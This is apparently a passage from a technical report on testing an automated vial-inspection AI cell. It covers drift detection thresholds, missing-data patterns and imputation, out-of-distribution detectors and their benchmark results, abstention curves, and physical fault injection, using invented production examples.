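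A threshold strict enough to make false alarms more than a thousand times rarer only about triples the number of vials needed to detect drift. The usual 5% level suits a single experiment, but it would stop the cell more than twice a day on false alarms. The delay depends far more on the size of the drift than on the threshold. Detecting a drop of 0.1 standard deviations takes 1,912 vials, while detecting a drop of one full standard deviation takes 20.

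The earlier criteria for the lamp allowed a false alarm in at most 5% of working shifts and a delay of at most 500 vials. A false-alarm rate of 0.01 per window exceeds the first limit, since it would cause false alarms in about 10% of working shifts, while a rate of 0.001 is well within it. A window of 478 vials can exceed the delay limit. If a drift begins just after a window has started, the first window that contains only affected vials ends almost 956 vials after the drift began. Overlapping windows shorten the delay, but they add tests and therefore false alarms.

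Watching more features also adds false alarms. With 50 independent features, each tested at 0.001, the cell would give about one false alarm a day. Testing each feature at 0.00002 instead (0.001 divided by 50) restores the original overall false-alarm rate but increases the window to about 730 vials.

The calculation also assumes that vials are independent, but neighbouring vials often come from the same batch of glass. This makes averages vary more than calculated and false alarms more frequent. The plant should therefore run the detector on archived photographs from normal production. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.001 per window, it needs 2,995 windows without an alarm, or about 143 days of photographs.

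Published false alarm rates are hard to compare with this one because the definitions differ. Cerqueira and colleagues count false alarms per fixed number of inputs, and Iovine and colleagues give the share of alarms that are false.

### What if the shift does no harm?

Many shifts that a detector finds don't affect the model's performance, and engineers who get too many unnecessary alarms may start to ignore them. In a review of 94 studies, Leest and colleagues cite reports from practitioners that some shifts are harmless and that some failures cause no detectable shift.

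In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested drift detectors on two models that read chest X-rays. They altered the images with ten kinds of change, each at three strengths. A detector that monitored the numbers inside the network raised an alarm in 97% of the tests, and one that monitored the model's outputs did so in 52%. The researchers then made six changes to the internal numbers that left every output the same, apart from rounding. Only the first detector raised an alarm, and it did so all six times. The models were weak, with AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, but two better models gave the same result.

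The best signal to watch, however, depends on which kind of harm to performance matters. The change in the average output predicted fairly well how much the Brier score would worsen. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth. For the loss of AUROC, the same signal was a worse predictor than assuming the average loss from other kinds of shift, and the internal numbers were the best predictor.

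Some methods estimate performance without new correct answers. One of them, importance weighting, gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose 20% of the defective test vials were greenish and the rest were clear, and the cell caught 86% of defects in greenish glass and 96% in clear glass, or 94% overall. If half of the defective vials are now greenish, the estimate falls to 91%. The estimate is correct only if the relation between photograph and defect has not changed within each type of glass.

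Optimal transport instead pairs new cases with old ones and assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the correct answers have not. In the experiment with the music service, Leest and colleagues compared both methods on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number between 0 and 1.

| Cause of the shift | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport | Error if one assumes no change |
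|---|---|---|---|
| Customers changed their behaviour | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| A faulty database join | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.06 |

Each method worked only when its assumption about the cause was right. When both causes were present, assuming that nothing had happened gave more accurate results. Leest and colleagues recommend using pipeline records, such as whether each join succeeded, to reproduce the causes separately on old data with known answers.

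A plant could use a harm estimate to filter its alarms. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), on models for tabular data, proposes raising an alarm only when the inputs have shifted and the estimated harm exceeds a limit. The second condition can only remove alarms, so it can't make false alarms more frequent, but it can remove a correct alarm if the estimate is wrong. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) treats any increase in error as harmful in its experiments, whereas a plant would probably set the limit above zero.

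Labeling a small number of cases can be enough to show whether drift is harmful. Rabanser and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, then had people label only the cases it most confidently identified as new. They needed labels for only 0.1% to 1% of the sample. Because these are the most unusual cases, the result may overstate the harm across the whole sample.

The kind of drift is worth checking before retraining the model. In Oda's simulations, retraining after a change in the inputs alone used 2,000 labelled cases and raised accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. Retraining after one change in the relation between input and answer raised accuracy from 60% to 86%.

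Before release, testers know the correct answer for every vial in an artificial shift, so they can check a harm estimate directly. In the lamp test, they would compare the estimated sensitivity with the measured one at each light level. If the estimate is still 93% when the measured sensitivity has dropped to 80%, the plant should not use it to suppress alarms.

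## How is a system tested for missing data?

To test how a system handles missing data, testers delete values from records whose correct answers they know, then check what the system does. Gaps in real records are seldom random, so deleting a few values at random, though easy, usually doesn't reproduce them. The result also depends on whether the system detects a gap and what it fills it with.

### Three patterns of missing data

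Statisticians sort gaps by what makes a value more likely to be missing. The vial examples are invented.

| Pattern | What the chance of a gap depends on | Clinical example | Example in the vial cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing completely at random | Nothing about the case | A laboratory drops a blood sample | A loose cable loses one weight in 20 |
| Missing at random | Other values that are on record | Doctors order a cholesterol test mainly for patients over 40, and every record gives the patient's age | The scale times out more often on one product, and the record names the product |
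| Missing not at random | The unseen value itself | A doctor orders a blood test only when a patient looks ill, so most of the absent results would have been normal | Underfilled vials slide off the scale before the reading settles |

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because such gaps are not random in the everyday sense. The doctor's missing blood test would also count as "missing at random" if the record contained everything that worried the doctor. Testers usually can't tell from the records which pattern applies, because the values they would need are the missing ones. *MissMecha* (2025), which presents a software tool for deleting data under each pattern, calls detecting the pattern an open problem. Testers should therefore try all three patterns.

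### When the pattern changes

Whether a value is recorded can be evidence about the patient's health. *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* (Sisk, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this informative presence. *Prediction with Missing Data* (Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts severe brain injury partly from whether the patient takes blood thinners. Patients with a brain injury are often unable to say what they take. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of patients have such an injury, and that the answer is missing for 80% of them and for 10% of the others. Then the answer is missing for 17% of all patients, and 47% of those patients have a brain injury.

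A model that uses the gap as a clue can therefore be more accurate than one that ignores it. But it can become inaccurate if the hospital starts importing medication lists from pharmacies and the few remaining gaps are clerical errors. Patients with a gap would then have the ordinary 10% risk, while the model would still predict 47%.

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) gave the name "missingness shift" to cases where the patients and their outcomes stay the same but the reasons for gaps in the data change. At one regional healthcare provider, only 40.5% of 121,329 adults tested for COVID-19 had a vaccination on record, although public health data put the share of vaccinated adults in the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many of the others had probably been vaccinated elsewhere. If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form,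 the recorded rate would jump without any change in anyone's health.

Putting a model into use can itself change which data are missing. Groenwold warns in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems* that this may happen once staff know which measurements are useful for prediction. For example, doctors may start ordering a blood test for patients who don't look ill because the model uses the result. Records from before the model was in use won't show this change, so testers have to simulate it.

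In *When Does Task-Aware Imputation Matter?*, Salvador, Sequeira and Cardoso (2026) measured how classifiers perform when the share of missing values differs between training and testing. Using 36 data sets, they trained classifiers with 10% or 30% of values missing and tested them with other shares missing, up to 70%. With five standard methods of filling the gaps, the classifiers kept only 69% to 70% of their accuracy on complete data. At that rate, a classifier that is right 90% of the time on complete data would be right about 63% of the time.

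The paper's own method, which learns to fill gaps and classify at the same time, kept 82%. Its advantage depended on how much more data was missing in testing than in training. When the missing share rose from 10% to 50%, the method beat the best standard method by 12 percentage points on average. When the share rose only to 30%, it did 1.5 points worse. A test at a single missing rate could therefore favour either method.

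### Filling a gap when a prediction is due

In 2020 Sperrin, Martin, Sisk and Peek argued that missing data should be handled differently for prediction than for research into causes. A researcher studying causes wants an unbiased estimate of an effect, such as that of blood pressure on heart disease, whereas a doctor wants an accurate estimate of an individual patient's risk.

Multiple imputation is a standard method in research but is hard to apply when a system is in use. The researcher fits a model that predicts the missing value from the others, draws several plausible values from it, analyses each completed data set and combines the results. The model must include the outcome, because leaving it out distorts the estimated link between the input and the outcome. A system in use doesn't have the outcome yet, because that is what it is supposed to predict. For the cell, filling in a vial's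 weight this way would require knowing already whether the vial was defective. Many versions of the method also need the original data or a lot of computing power.

Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) simulated 600 scenarios in *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods* to find out which methods work together. They conclude that if a model will have to work with missing data, its makers should fill the gaps in the same way during development, testing and use. A common combination, multiple imputation in testing and averages in use, gave misleading estimates of performance. The error came mainly from the method used in testing rather than the one used in development.

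Part of this result follows by definition, because the study counted performance under the planned method as the true value. The simulations also had only two inputs, and only one had gaps. The practical advice still seems sound, because a test should run the same software that will be used in practice. QRISK, a widely used British calculator of heart disease risk, doesn't follow this advice. Its developers used multiple imputation and aimed at patients with complete data, but in use the calculator fills gaps with averages or the most common value.

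Filling in missing values accurately doesn't guarantee a good prediction. Across all their scenarios, Salvador and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.16 to 0.32, between how well a method reconstructed the missing values and how accurate the classifier then was. Testers should therefore measure the accuracy of the final decision as well as the error in the filled values.

### Four ways to respond

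The system can refuse to give a result until the missing value arrives. *Methodological issues of the electronic health records' use* reports that most health prediction models can't estimate a risk when an input is missing. Refusing is safe if somebody can supply the value, for instance by putting a vial back on the scale.

A system can fill in a missing value, most simply with the average from the training data. In the vial cell this would be dangerous, because the average weight is that of a properly filled vial, so every underfilled vial without a reading would appear to have the right weight. Estimating the weight from the liquid level in the photograph would be better, but testers would have to check that this works for underfilled vials too.

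Models also differ in how well they handle filled-in values. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025) removed fields and filled them with averages or the most common value. On yes-or-no tasks, LightGBM, a widely used tree-based model, lost 6.5% of its accuracy on average with 20% of the fields removed and 19.2% with 40% removed. NODE, a neural network, lost 0.9% and 3.1%.

**Training for missing inputs.** Developers can train a separate model for each combination of available inputs. Ten inputs that can each be missing would require 1,024 models, many with too few examples, but the cell would need only two, one with the fill weight and one without. Developers can also train a single model while deleting values at random. *SHIFT* (2026) describes such a model for predicting cancer survival from genetic data. In a group of US patients, 175 of the 197 inputs were missing. Training with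 random deletions made the model more robust for that group, and the missing values didn't have to be filled in.

As with drift, AUROC can hide a loss of performance in a model trained to handle missing data. *A Clinical Point Cloud Paradigm for In-Hospital Mortality Prediction* (2026) compares models that combine several types of hospital data. When the share of missing data types rose from 56% to 90%, the AUROC of one model, RedCore, fell only from 91.7 to 91.0 on a scale of 100, while its F1 score fell from 60.3 to 55.5.

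If the cell abstains, it returns "undecided" and a person inspects the vial. Testers have to check the field that the rest of the system reads, because Vohra's medical models sometimes output both a note that an image was missing and the name of a disease.

### Gaps that look like data

None of these responses helps if the system doesn't detect that a value is missing. A scale may send 0 when it has no reading, a form may insert a default, or a database may return yesterday's value. In the vaccination records that Zhou and colleagues describe, an unvaccinated patient looked the same as one whose vaccination nobody had recorded.

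When inputs are missing, a model can provably do worse than if it guessed the average every time. This can happen when two inputs normally offset each other and one arrives as zero. For example, the weight of a vial's contents is the weight of the full vial minus that of the empty one. If the empty weight arrives as zero, every vial seems overfilled.

The remedy is to add a separate marker for each value that indicates whether it is present. Zhou and colleagues show that with such markers the best predictor stays the same after a missingness shift if the gaps are random or depend only on fields that are always recorded. The brain injury example doesn't meet that condition, so markers alone wouldn't solve it.

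A range check catches a weight of zero, but not a plausible wrong value. For example, a 70 kg patient weighs 154 pounds, and 154 is also a possible weight in kilograms. If a clinic's software switches from kilograms to pounds without changing the label, only a comparison with earlier records or the patient's other data is likely to reveal the error.

A repeated old value is easier to detect because real measurements vary. Suppose the fill weights are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 20 mg, and the scale reads to the nearest milligram. Two neighbouring vials would then have the same reading about 1.4% of the time. An alarm that sounds after four identical readings in a row would go off by chance about once in 25 days, and one that sounds after five would do so about once in four years. The five-reading alarm would detect a frozen scale after four wrong weights.

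Leest and colleagues reproduced such faults in the music service's old records by replacing recent listening figures with older ones and changing how the software converted payment data. In an illustrative twelve-week run, a failed database join affected many customers in one week, but repairing it would have improved the predictions very little. In another week, correcting a changed currency unit would have improved them by far the most. The number of affected records is a poor guide to the harm, so each fault needs its own test.

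### Which values to remove

| What testers remove | Example in the vial cell | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Each field alone | The fill weight of every vial | How much the model depends on that field |
| Fields that fail together | All the product settings | Failures that stay hidden while one field can stand in for another |
| Values in a burst | The weights of 500 vials in a row | Whether people can handle the extra work |
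| Values in a pattern tied to the outcome | The weights of underfilled vials more often than others | Whether gaps hide the defects that matter |

Cheng and colleagues first removed one field at a time, then sets of fields in order of their correlation with the answer, and finally random sets. Performance loss grew roughly in line with the correlation of the removed fields, which suggests testing the most correlated fields first when time is short. Random sets are less realistic, because fields from the same table or cable tend to disappear together. *Ten simple rules for initial data analysis* recommends checking which values are missing at the same time, and testers can use the result to choose which fields to remove together.

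Bursts of missing data can create a backlog even if the model treats every vial separately. Suppose 500 of the day's 10,000 vials lack a weight and a person can inspect 60 undecided vials an hour. Spread over 24 hours, the gaps produce about 21 undecided vials an hour. In one burst, all 500 arrive within 72 minutes, and about 430 are still waiting when it ends. Inspecting those takes another seven hours.

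*Communication-constrained multiagent risk estimation* (2026) offers a useful design for testing gaps tied to the outcome. Its simulated data on adults with sore throats had 10% of values missing in nine fields during training and 30% in the stress tests. In one test, the gaps were random. In another, they depended only on age, length of illness and cough, which were always recorded. In the third, positive findings were more likely to be missing. Because the expected share of missing values was the same in all three, testers can attribute differences in the results to the pattern of missing data rather than the amount.

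*MVIAnalyzer* (2025) combines four arrangements of gaps, three patterns and five missing rates into 60 cases. A plant with few inputs can run fewer cases, but they should include a missing rate well above the expected rate.

### A total that hides the failure

Suppose the cell's sensitivity is 98% for the 95% of defective vials that have a fill weight and 70% for the rest. Its overall sensitivity is

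0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 70% = 96.6%.

This detection rate would pass a 95% minimum, even though the 5% of defective vials without a recorded weight account for 44% of the misses. Leaving incomplete records out of the test would raise the rate to 98% and hide the problem completely.

Overall sensitivity also depends on how often defective vials lack a weight, and that rate can change. If 11% of them lacked one, overall sensitivity would fall just below 95% with no change in the model. This could happen even if the scale still failed on only 5% of all vials, because defective vials might lack a weight more often than sound ones.

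The criterion that catches the failure applies only to the incomplete cases. The cell must reject or send to a person at least 95% of the defective vials that have no fill weight. To show this with 95% confidence, testers need to run 59 such vials and have none accepted. Waiting for that many gaps to occur naturally would take about 1,180 defective vials, or 59 days of production, so testers can instead remove the weights themselves, which takes only 59 defective vials.

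An overall sensitivity of 70% could mean that the cell still catches nearly every cracked vial, because the camera can see cracks, but misses most underfilled ones. Underfilled vials therefore need their own 59 tests. The cell could meet the criterion by sending every vial without a weight to a person, but at a missing rate of 5% that would be 500 vials a day. The plan should therefore set a limit on missing weights, above which the cell stops.

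## How is a system tested for unusual inputs?

A vial can be unlike anything in the training data even when its photograph, weight and product settings are all present. Before testing how the cell handles such a vial, the testers have to decide which response is correct, which depends on why the input is unusual.

| Case | Invented example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Rare but within the intended use | A ring-shaped crack that appears twice a year | Reject the vial |
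| Outside the intended use | An ampoule from another production line | Return "undecided" |
| Corrupted | A transmission error turns half the photograph grey | Photograph the vial again, and return "undecided" if that fails |

A detector that flags any unfamiliar input treats all three alike. The boundaries between them can also be unclear. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) points out that it is hard to decide whether a badly corrupted image should keep its original label, so anyone who builds a test set makes subjective choices. A plant can settle many of these choices in its approved description of the input space.

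### How a detector scores an input

Most detectors reuse the trained classifier. They reduce each input to one number and flag the input if the number crosses a threshold.

The simplest number is the confidence score. The classifier calculates a value *z*, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these values into probabilities that add up to 1:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*.

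The confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. If a normal vial has logits of 6 for "accept" and 2 for "reject", the model assigns "accept" a probability of 98.2%. An ampoule with logits of 3 and −1 gets the same 98.2%, because the probability depends only on the difference between the logits.

The energy score also uses the size of the logits:

energy = −ln(sum of exp(*z*ⱼ) over all classes *j*).

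The vial's energy is −6.02 and the ampoule's is −3.02. Higher energy counts as more unusual, so the energy score separates two inputs that the confidence score cannot. It helps only if unusual inputs produce smaller logits.

Distance scores use an earlier stage of the calculation. Before it computes the logits, the network turns the photograph into a list of numbers called features. Developers calculate the average features μ of each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the features normally vary together. For a new photograph with features *e*, the squared Mahalanobis distance to a class is

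(*e* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*e* − μ),

and the score is the smallest such distance over all classes. Dividing by the normal variation means that a deviation counts for more in a stable feature. With two unrelated features whose standard deviations are 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and 0.25 in the second. A simpler version measures the distance to the nearest training photographs.

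A conformal test turns any of these scores into a p-value. The plant scores *n* normal vials that the developers did not use in training. For each new vial it calculates

*p* = (1 + number of those *n* vials that score at least as unusual) / (*n* + 1).

If 19 of 999 normal vials score at least as unusual as the new one, *p* is 2%. A normal new vial is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 1% chance of being one of the ten most unusual. Flagging every vial with *p* at or below 1% will therefore flag, on average, at most 1% of normal vials. With *n* normal vials for comparison, the smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 of them.

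This guarantee holds for any model and any score, but it covers only false alarms. A detector that scores vials at random would also meet it but catch only 1% of the unusual ones.

The guarantee also assumes that the new vial and the earlier ones are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A change of glass breaks that assumption. Pal and colleagues warn that even when the assumption holds, errors can be concentrated in conditions with little data. For example, a false alarm rate of 1% overall could be 0.5% on the plant's common products and 20% on one that makes up 2.5% of production.

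### Two meanings of one measure

Researchers usually report the AUROC, which here is the chance that a random unusual input scores as more unusual than a random normal one.

They also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, which is defined in two ways. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts unusual inputs as the positives. The threshold is set so that the detector flags 95% of unusual inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of normal inputs it wrongly flags. *ICONIC-444* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) counts normal inputs as the positives. The detector then accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR@95 is the share of unusual inputs it misses. A value of 40% could therefore mean that the cell flags four in ten good vials or that it lets through four in ten foreign objects. A plant should ask its supplier which definition the quoted figure uses.

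### What the benchmarks found

OpenOOD made comparisons of detectors more consistent. Its 2023 version tested nearly 40 methods, many of them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Later benchmarks applied many of the same methods to other kinds of data. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) used tissue slides, surgical video and brain scans. Krumpl and colleagues photographed 3.1 million small objects, mostly foods, as they fell through an industrial sorting machine. The table gives the AUROC for inputs that differ only slightly from the training data.

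| Detector | Everyday photographs (Zhang and colleagues) | Medical images (Gutbrod and colleagues) | Sorting machine (Krumpl and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76% | 53% | 80% |
| Energy | 76% | 49% | 78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55% | 79% | 82% |
| Nearest neighbours | 71% | 72% | 84% |
| Gram | 62% | Not tested | 88% |

Gram checks whether the relations between features, at several layers of the network, stay within the range seen in training. It was among the weaker methods on everyday photographs but the best on the sorting machine. Both later teams suggest that distance and other feature-based scores do better on medical and industrial images because those images vary less. The vial cell has a fixed camera and lighting, so it is probably more like the sorting machine than ImageNet, but the plant would still have to test several detectors on its own vials.

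The sorting-machine results also show that detection depends heavily on how unusual an input is. In one task, the classifier learned seven kinds of almond product. Other foods counted as slightly unusual, glass or stones as more unusual, and photographs of unrelated scenes as extremely unusual. A fourth group imitated camera failures and transmission errors. The table gives the share of unusual inputs that each detector missed when it kept 95% of the good items, averaged over four tasks and two types of network.

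| Detector | Other foods | Non-food objects | Unrelated photographs | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 69% | 61% | 57% | 62% |
| Energy | 60% | 49% | 56% | 54% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 37% | 20% | 24% |
| Nearest neighbours | 44% | 34% | 19% | 20% |
| Gram | 36% | 20% | 0% | 0.4% |

Krumpl and colleagues consider losing 5% of good items unacceptable in most real uses. In the cell, that would mean losing 500 good vials a day. When Gram was set to keep 99% of good items, it missed 55% of the other foods and 37% of the non-food objects.

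Detectors can miss inputs that look grossly unusual to a person. In the almond task, Gram missed 91% of wood pellets and 58% of cigarette butts when set to keep 95% of good items. In the surgical video, a detector called ViM, which combines features and logits, had an AUROC of 81% on similar operations but 55% on bowel polyps and eye surgery. The classifier gave higher confidence to its "no instrument" class on pictures of polyps than on its normal images. It also labelled unfamiliar robotic instruments as graspers with an average confidence of 94%, compared with 79% for the familiar images it labelled that way.

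A detector can score well by responding to the wrong cue. The best medical detector, which combines Mahalanobis distances from many layers, averaged 96% on slightly unusual images. Gutbrod and colleagues call this result potentially misleading because the method mostly picked up differences between scanners. It did much worse on tissue that contained a different type of cell but came from the same scanner and institution. The plant should therefore photograph its unusual vials with the work cell's own camera. Otherwise, the detector may pass the test by recognising a change of camera.

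*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using unusual images from ImageNet itself. It found 655 images that belonged to none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, although the original annotators had put each of them in one. When set to accept 95% of normal images, every combination of model and detector missed at least 51% of the unusual ones.

Uncertainty scores can also miss most unfamiliar inputs in language tests. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained BART, a language model from 2020, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its accuracy on familiar material was 96.3%. When the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar pairs, uncertainty scores failed to flag more than 95% of the pairs from one unfamiliar collection and more than 92%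 from another. The first result isn't clearly a failure, because that collection uses the same three relations, and a model that judges them correctly has no reason to abstain. With current general-purpose models, testers can also check directly whether the model abstains, as Gu and colleagues did by removing the images from medical questions.

### Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues argue that better tuning will not solve the problem. They think a detector should estimate whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Distance scores instead measure whether the input's features are atypical, and confidence and energy scores measure whether the model is uncertain which known class applies.

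A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog. It therefore gave dogs nearly the same features as cats, and the distance score detected dogs with an AUROC of 54%. Uncertainty can also make normal inputs look unusual. Some normal ImageNet photographs show objects from several categories, which makes the model uncertain, and uncertainty scores barely separated these photographs from unusual images (AUROC about 60%).

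One common remedy, training a model to be uncertain about a set of outliers, lowered its accuracy on altered photographs of familiar objects by more than 10%. Another, adding an "anything else" class, worked only for objects like the examples in that class. A model that learned the class from cups and skyscrapers recognised bottles and cans as unusual, but not hamsters and mice.

Larger models help detect unusual images, but some error remains. To estimate the best result any detector could achieve, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of both normal and unusual images. Even with the largest model they tried, the error was more than 5%. They call this error irreducible, which seems too strong because their classifier used only the last layer of features. Detectors such as Gram also use earlier layers, which may contain information that the last layer lacks.

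*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) found that some apparent failures come from the test itself. A detector for scanned documents had an AUROC of 33%, far worse than guessing. The test had labelled memos as unusual, but memos were in both the model's training data and the detector's reference set of normal inputs. After Balachandran removed them from both and retrained the model, the AUROC was 91%. But the corrected experiments also support Li and colleagues. In 19 settings, a classifier trained with examples of the unusual inputs separated them from normal ones with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without such examples did as well.

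Another objection is that a plant mainly needs to know whether the verdict is wrong, wherever the input came from. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* instead proposes detecting inputs that the model can't handle, which it describes as outside the model's scope. The cell would then flag a familiar-looking vial that the model misjudges, but not an odd one that it judges correctly. This requires different detectors, because methods tuned to find unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at finding a model's errors, according to *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026). *TrustLoRA* (Zhu and Zhang, 2025) tries to reject both inputs from unknown classes and misjudged inputs from known ones, and notes a possible trade-off between the two.

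Li and colleagues give good reason not to trust a detector on unusual inputs in general, but a plant can still measure how well one works on the foreign objects the plant expects. It can also add checks that don't depend on the classifier's features. For example, simply measuring the container's outline would catch an ampoule even if the classifier had never learned to tell ampoules from vials.

### Why most flags are wrong

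Suppose that 10 of the cell's 10,000 daily vials are unusual, and that the detector catches 95% of unusual vials and flags 5% of normal ones. It then raises

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 9,990 = 9.5 + 499.5 = 509 flags a day.

Only 9 or 10 of the flags are right, or about one in 54. If the detector's scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, these figures correspond to an AUROC of 99%, which is high. Most flags are still wrong because normal vials are 999 times as common as unusual ones.

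A stricter threshold reduces the number of flags but misses more unusual vials. With the same illustrative detector, and a person who can inspect 60 vials an hour, the plant can choose among these settings:

| False alarm rate | Unusual vials caught | Flags a day | Share of flags that are right | Inspection time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5 of 10 | 509 | 2% | 8.5 hours |
| 1% | 8.3 of 10 | 108 | 8% | 1.8 hours |
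| 0.1% | 5.8 of 10 | 16 | 37% | 16 minutes |

Half the flags will be correct only if the false alarm rate is about a thousandth of the detection rate. The plant has to test separately how carefully people review flags when so many are false alarms.

The choice depends on how much harm a missed vial can do. If most of the unusual vials just have harmless scuffs of an unfamiliar shape, 0.1% may be enough. If some contain another company's medicine, the plant may accept 8.5 hours of inspection a day, or add a cheap check for that one hazard and use the stricter threshold for the rest.

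Testers need evidence for both the false alarm rate, which is easy to measure because normal vials are plentiful, and the detection rate. The 59 unusual vials needed to show a 95% detection rate should be of many kinds, because 59 scraps of the same label would show that rate only for that label.

### Testing abstention

A detector improves the cell's decisions only if it withholds verdicts that would have been wrong. To measure this, testers rank the test vials from least to most unusual, then calculate the error rate on the remaining vials as the cell skips more of the most unusual ones. In an illustrative example, the model makes 40 errors on 1,000 vials.

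| Share answered | Vials answered | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 95% | 950 | 19 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 900 | 9 | 1.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 6 | 0.75% |

If the cell abstained at random, the error rate would stay at about 4% however many answers it withheld. With a perfect ranking, the error rate would reach zero once the cell withheld 4% of its answers. Withholding the first 10% of answers removes 31 errors and withholding the next 10% removes only three more, so answering about 90% looks like a reasonable choice for the testers to confirm on new vials.

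Testers need separate results for the three cases because a single curve can hide the wrong kind of abstention. For ring-shaped cracks, they report the share answered and the share of those answers that are right, since a cell that returned "undecided" every time would not have shown that it can handle them. For ampoules, every verdict is an error, so the share answered should be close to zero. For corrupted photographs, testers also check that the second photograph is usable.

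### Separate examples for tuning and testing

Developers often use some unusual inputs to choose a detector's settings. If the test contains the same kinds of input, the detector only has to recognise kinds it was tuned on. Zhang and colleagues found this flaw in the first version of OpenOOD, where outliers used in training shared categories with those in the test. They now require the training and test outliers to come from different categories.

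The medical benchmark is weaker in this respect. Gutbrod and colleagues used different images for tuning and testing, but took both from the same unusual data sets. The detector that scored 96% also had its layer weights set using images from those sets, so it may do worse on other kinds of unusual images.

Developers who have no unusual examples can leave one class out of training and use it for the test, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests. The memo example shows that they must also remove the class from the detector's reference set. In the cell, they could leave out one type of closure, tune the detector on label scraps and test it on vials with that closure.

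Testers should also check that the unusual examples really are unusual. Rozumnyi and colleagues started from 2,597 ImageNet images that earlier reviewers had not been able to assign to a category. On closer inspection, 37% did contain an object from a known category, and another 38% remained ambiguous. Leaving the first group in the test would have lowered detectors' scores for correctly treating normal images as normal.

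### The cell's challenge case: a new glass supplier

The cell's approved description covers clear glass from two suppliers, and the plant is considering a third whose glass is slightly greener. Until the plant approves the new glass, these vials are outside the intended use and the cell should return "undecided". After approval, the cell should judge them correctly. The same vial therefore needs two tests, one for each requirement. All figures are illustrative.

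| Part of the test | Before approval | After approval |
|---|---|---|
| Material | 300 sound and 100 cracked vials of the new glass, from several batches | The same numbers of different vials |
| Required response | "Undecided" for at least 95% | The same detection limits as for the old glass, and "undecided" for at most 1% of sound vials |
| Pass | The cell gives a verdict on no more than 12 of the 400 | The confidence bounds meet both limits |
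| Void if | Developers used any vial of the new glass to tune the detector | Developers used any of these vials for training or tuning |

The limit of 12 comes from the exact binomial bound, which assumes the vials are independent, so the testers should also report each batch separately. A pass applies to this supplier's glass and is weak evidence about glass from a fourth supplier.

Suppose the detector flags 40% of the 400 new vials. It fails the first test because the cell gives a verdict on the other 240. If it also flags 40% of the sound vials after approval, it fails the second test. A conformal test calibrated on the old glass could produce this result despite its 1% guarantee, because the old and new vials are not exchangeable. The plant would have to recalibrate it with vials of the new glass and repeat the second test on different vials.

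The testers should also run the new vials in sequence, as they would arrive if the warehouse switched suppliers without telling anyone. At 10,000 vials a day, a detector that flags 40% of them would create 4,000 inspections, or about 67 hours of work. The cell needs a rule for clusters of flags, such as stopping after ten flags within 100 vials. At the normal flag rate of 1%, a set of 100 vials would almost never contain ten flags by chance. With the new glass, the cell would stop after about 25 vials.

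## How are physical faults tested?

Engineers test for physical faults by breaking part of the cell, or simulating the break, and measuring how the cell responds. This is called fault injection. They have to decide how the part will fail, where in the system to cause the failure and how quickly the cell must react.

### Fault models

A fault model describes a failure precisely enough for two testers to inject the same fault. "The camera fails" is too vague, because a camera can send a black picture, repeat an old one or send the right one too late. The cell may respond differently to each. The examples below are invented.

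| Part | Fault | Example in the vial cell |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Stuck | The camera keeps sending the photograph of one vial |
| Sensor | Noisy | Vibration makes the scale's readings jump |
| Sensor | Biased | The scale reads 30 mg too high |
| Sensor | Late | A photograph arrives when the next vial is already in place |
| Sensor | Blocked | A splash covers part of the lens |
| Motor | Weak | The arm moves more slowly than commanded |
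| Motor | Jammed | One joint of the arm locks |
| Motor | Slipping | The gripper closes but the vial slides out |
| Power | Lost, or briefly too low | The arm stops while holding a reject |
| Computer | Flipped bit or wrong arithmetic | The score for "reject" comes out too low |

The stuck camera may be the most dangerous of these faults for patients. If it freezes on a sound vial, the model accepts every vial that follows. A detector for unusual inputs would not flag the frozen photograph, because it looks normal. The brightness detector from the drift tests would raise an alarm only if the photograph were slightly darker than average, which has a chance of about 44%. Even then, the alarm would come after 478 vials, when the model would have accepted about one defective vial on average. A much simpler and better check is to stop the cell when two photographs match in every pixel, which almost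 never happens with a working camera.

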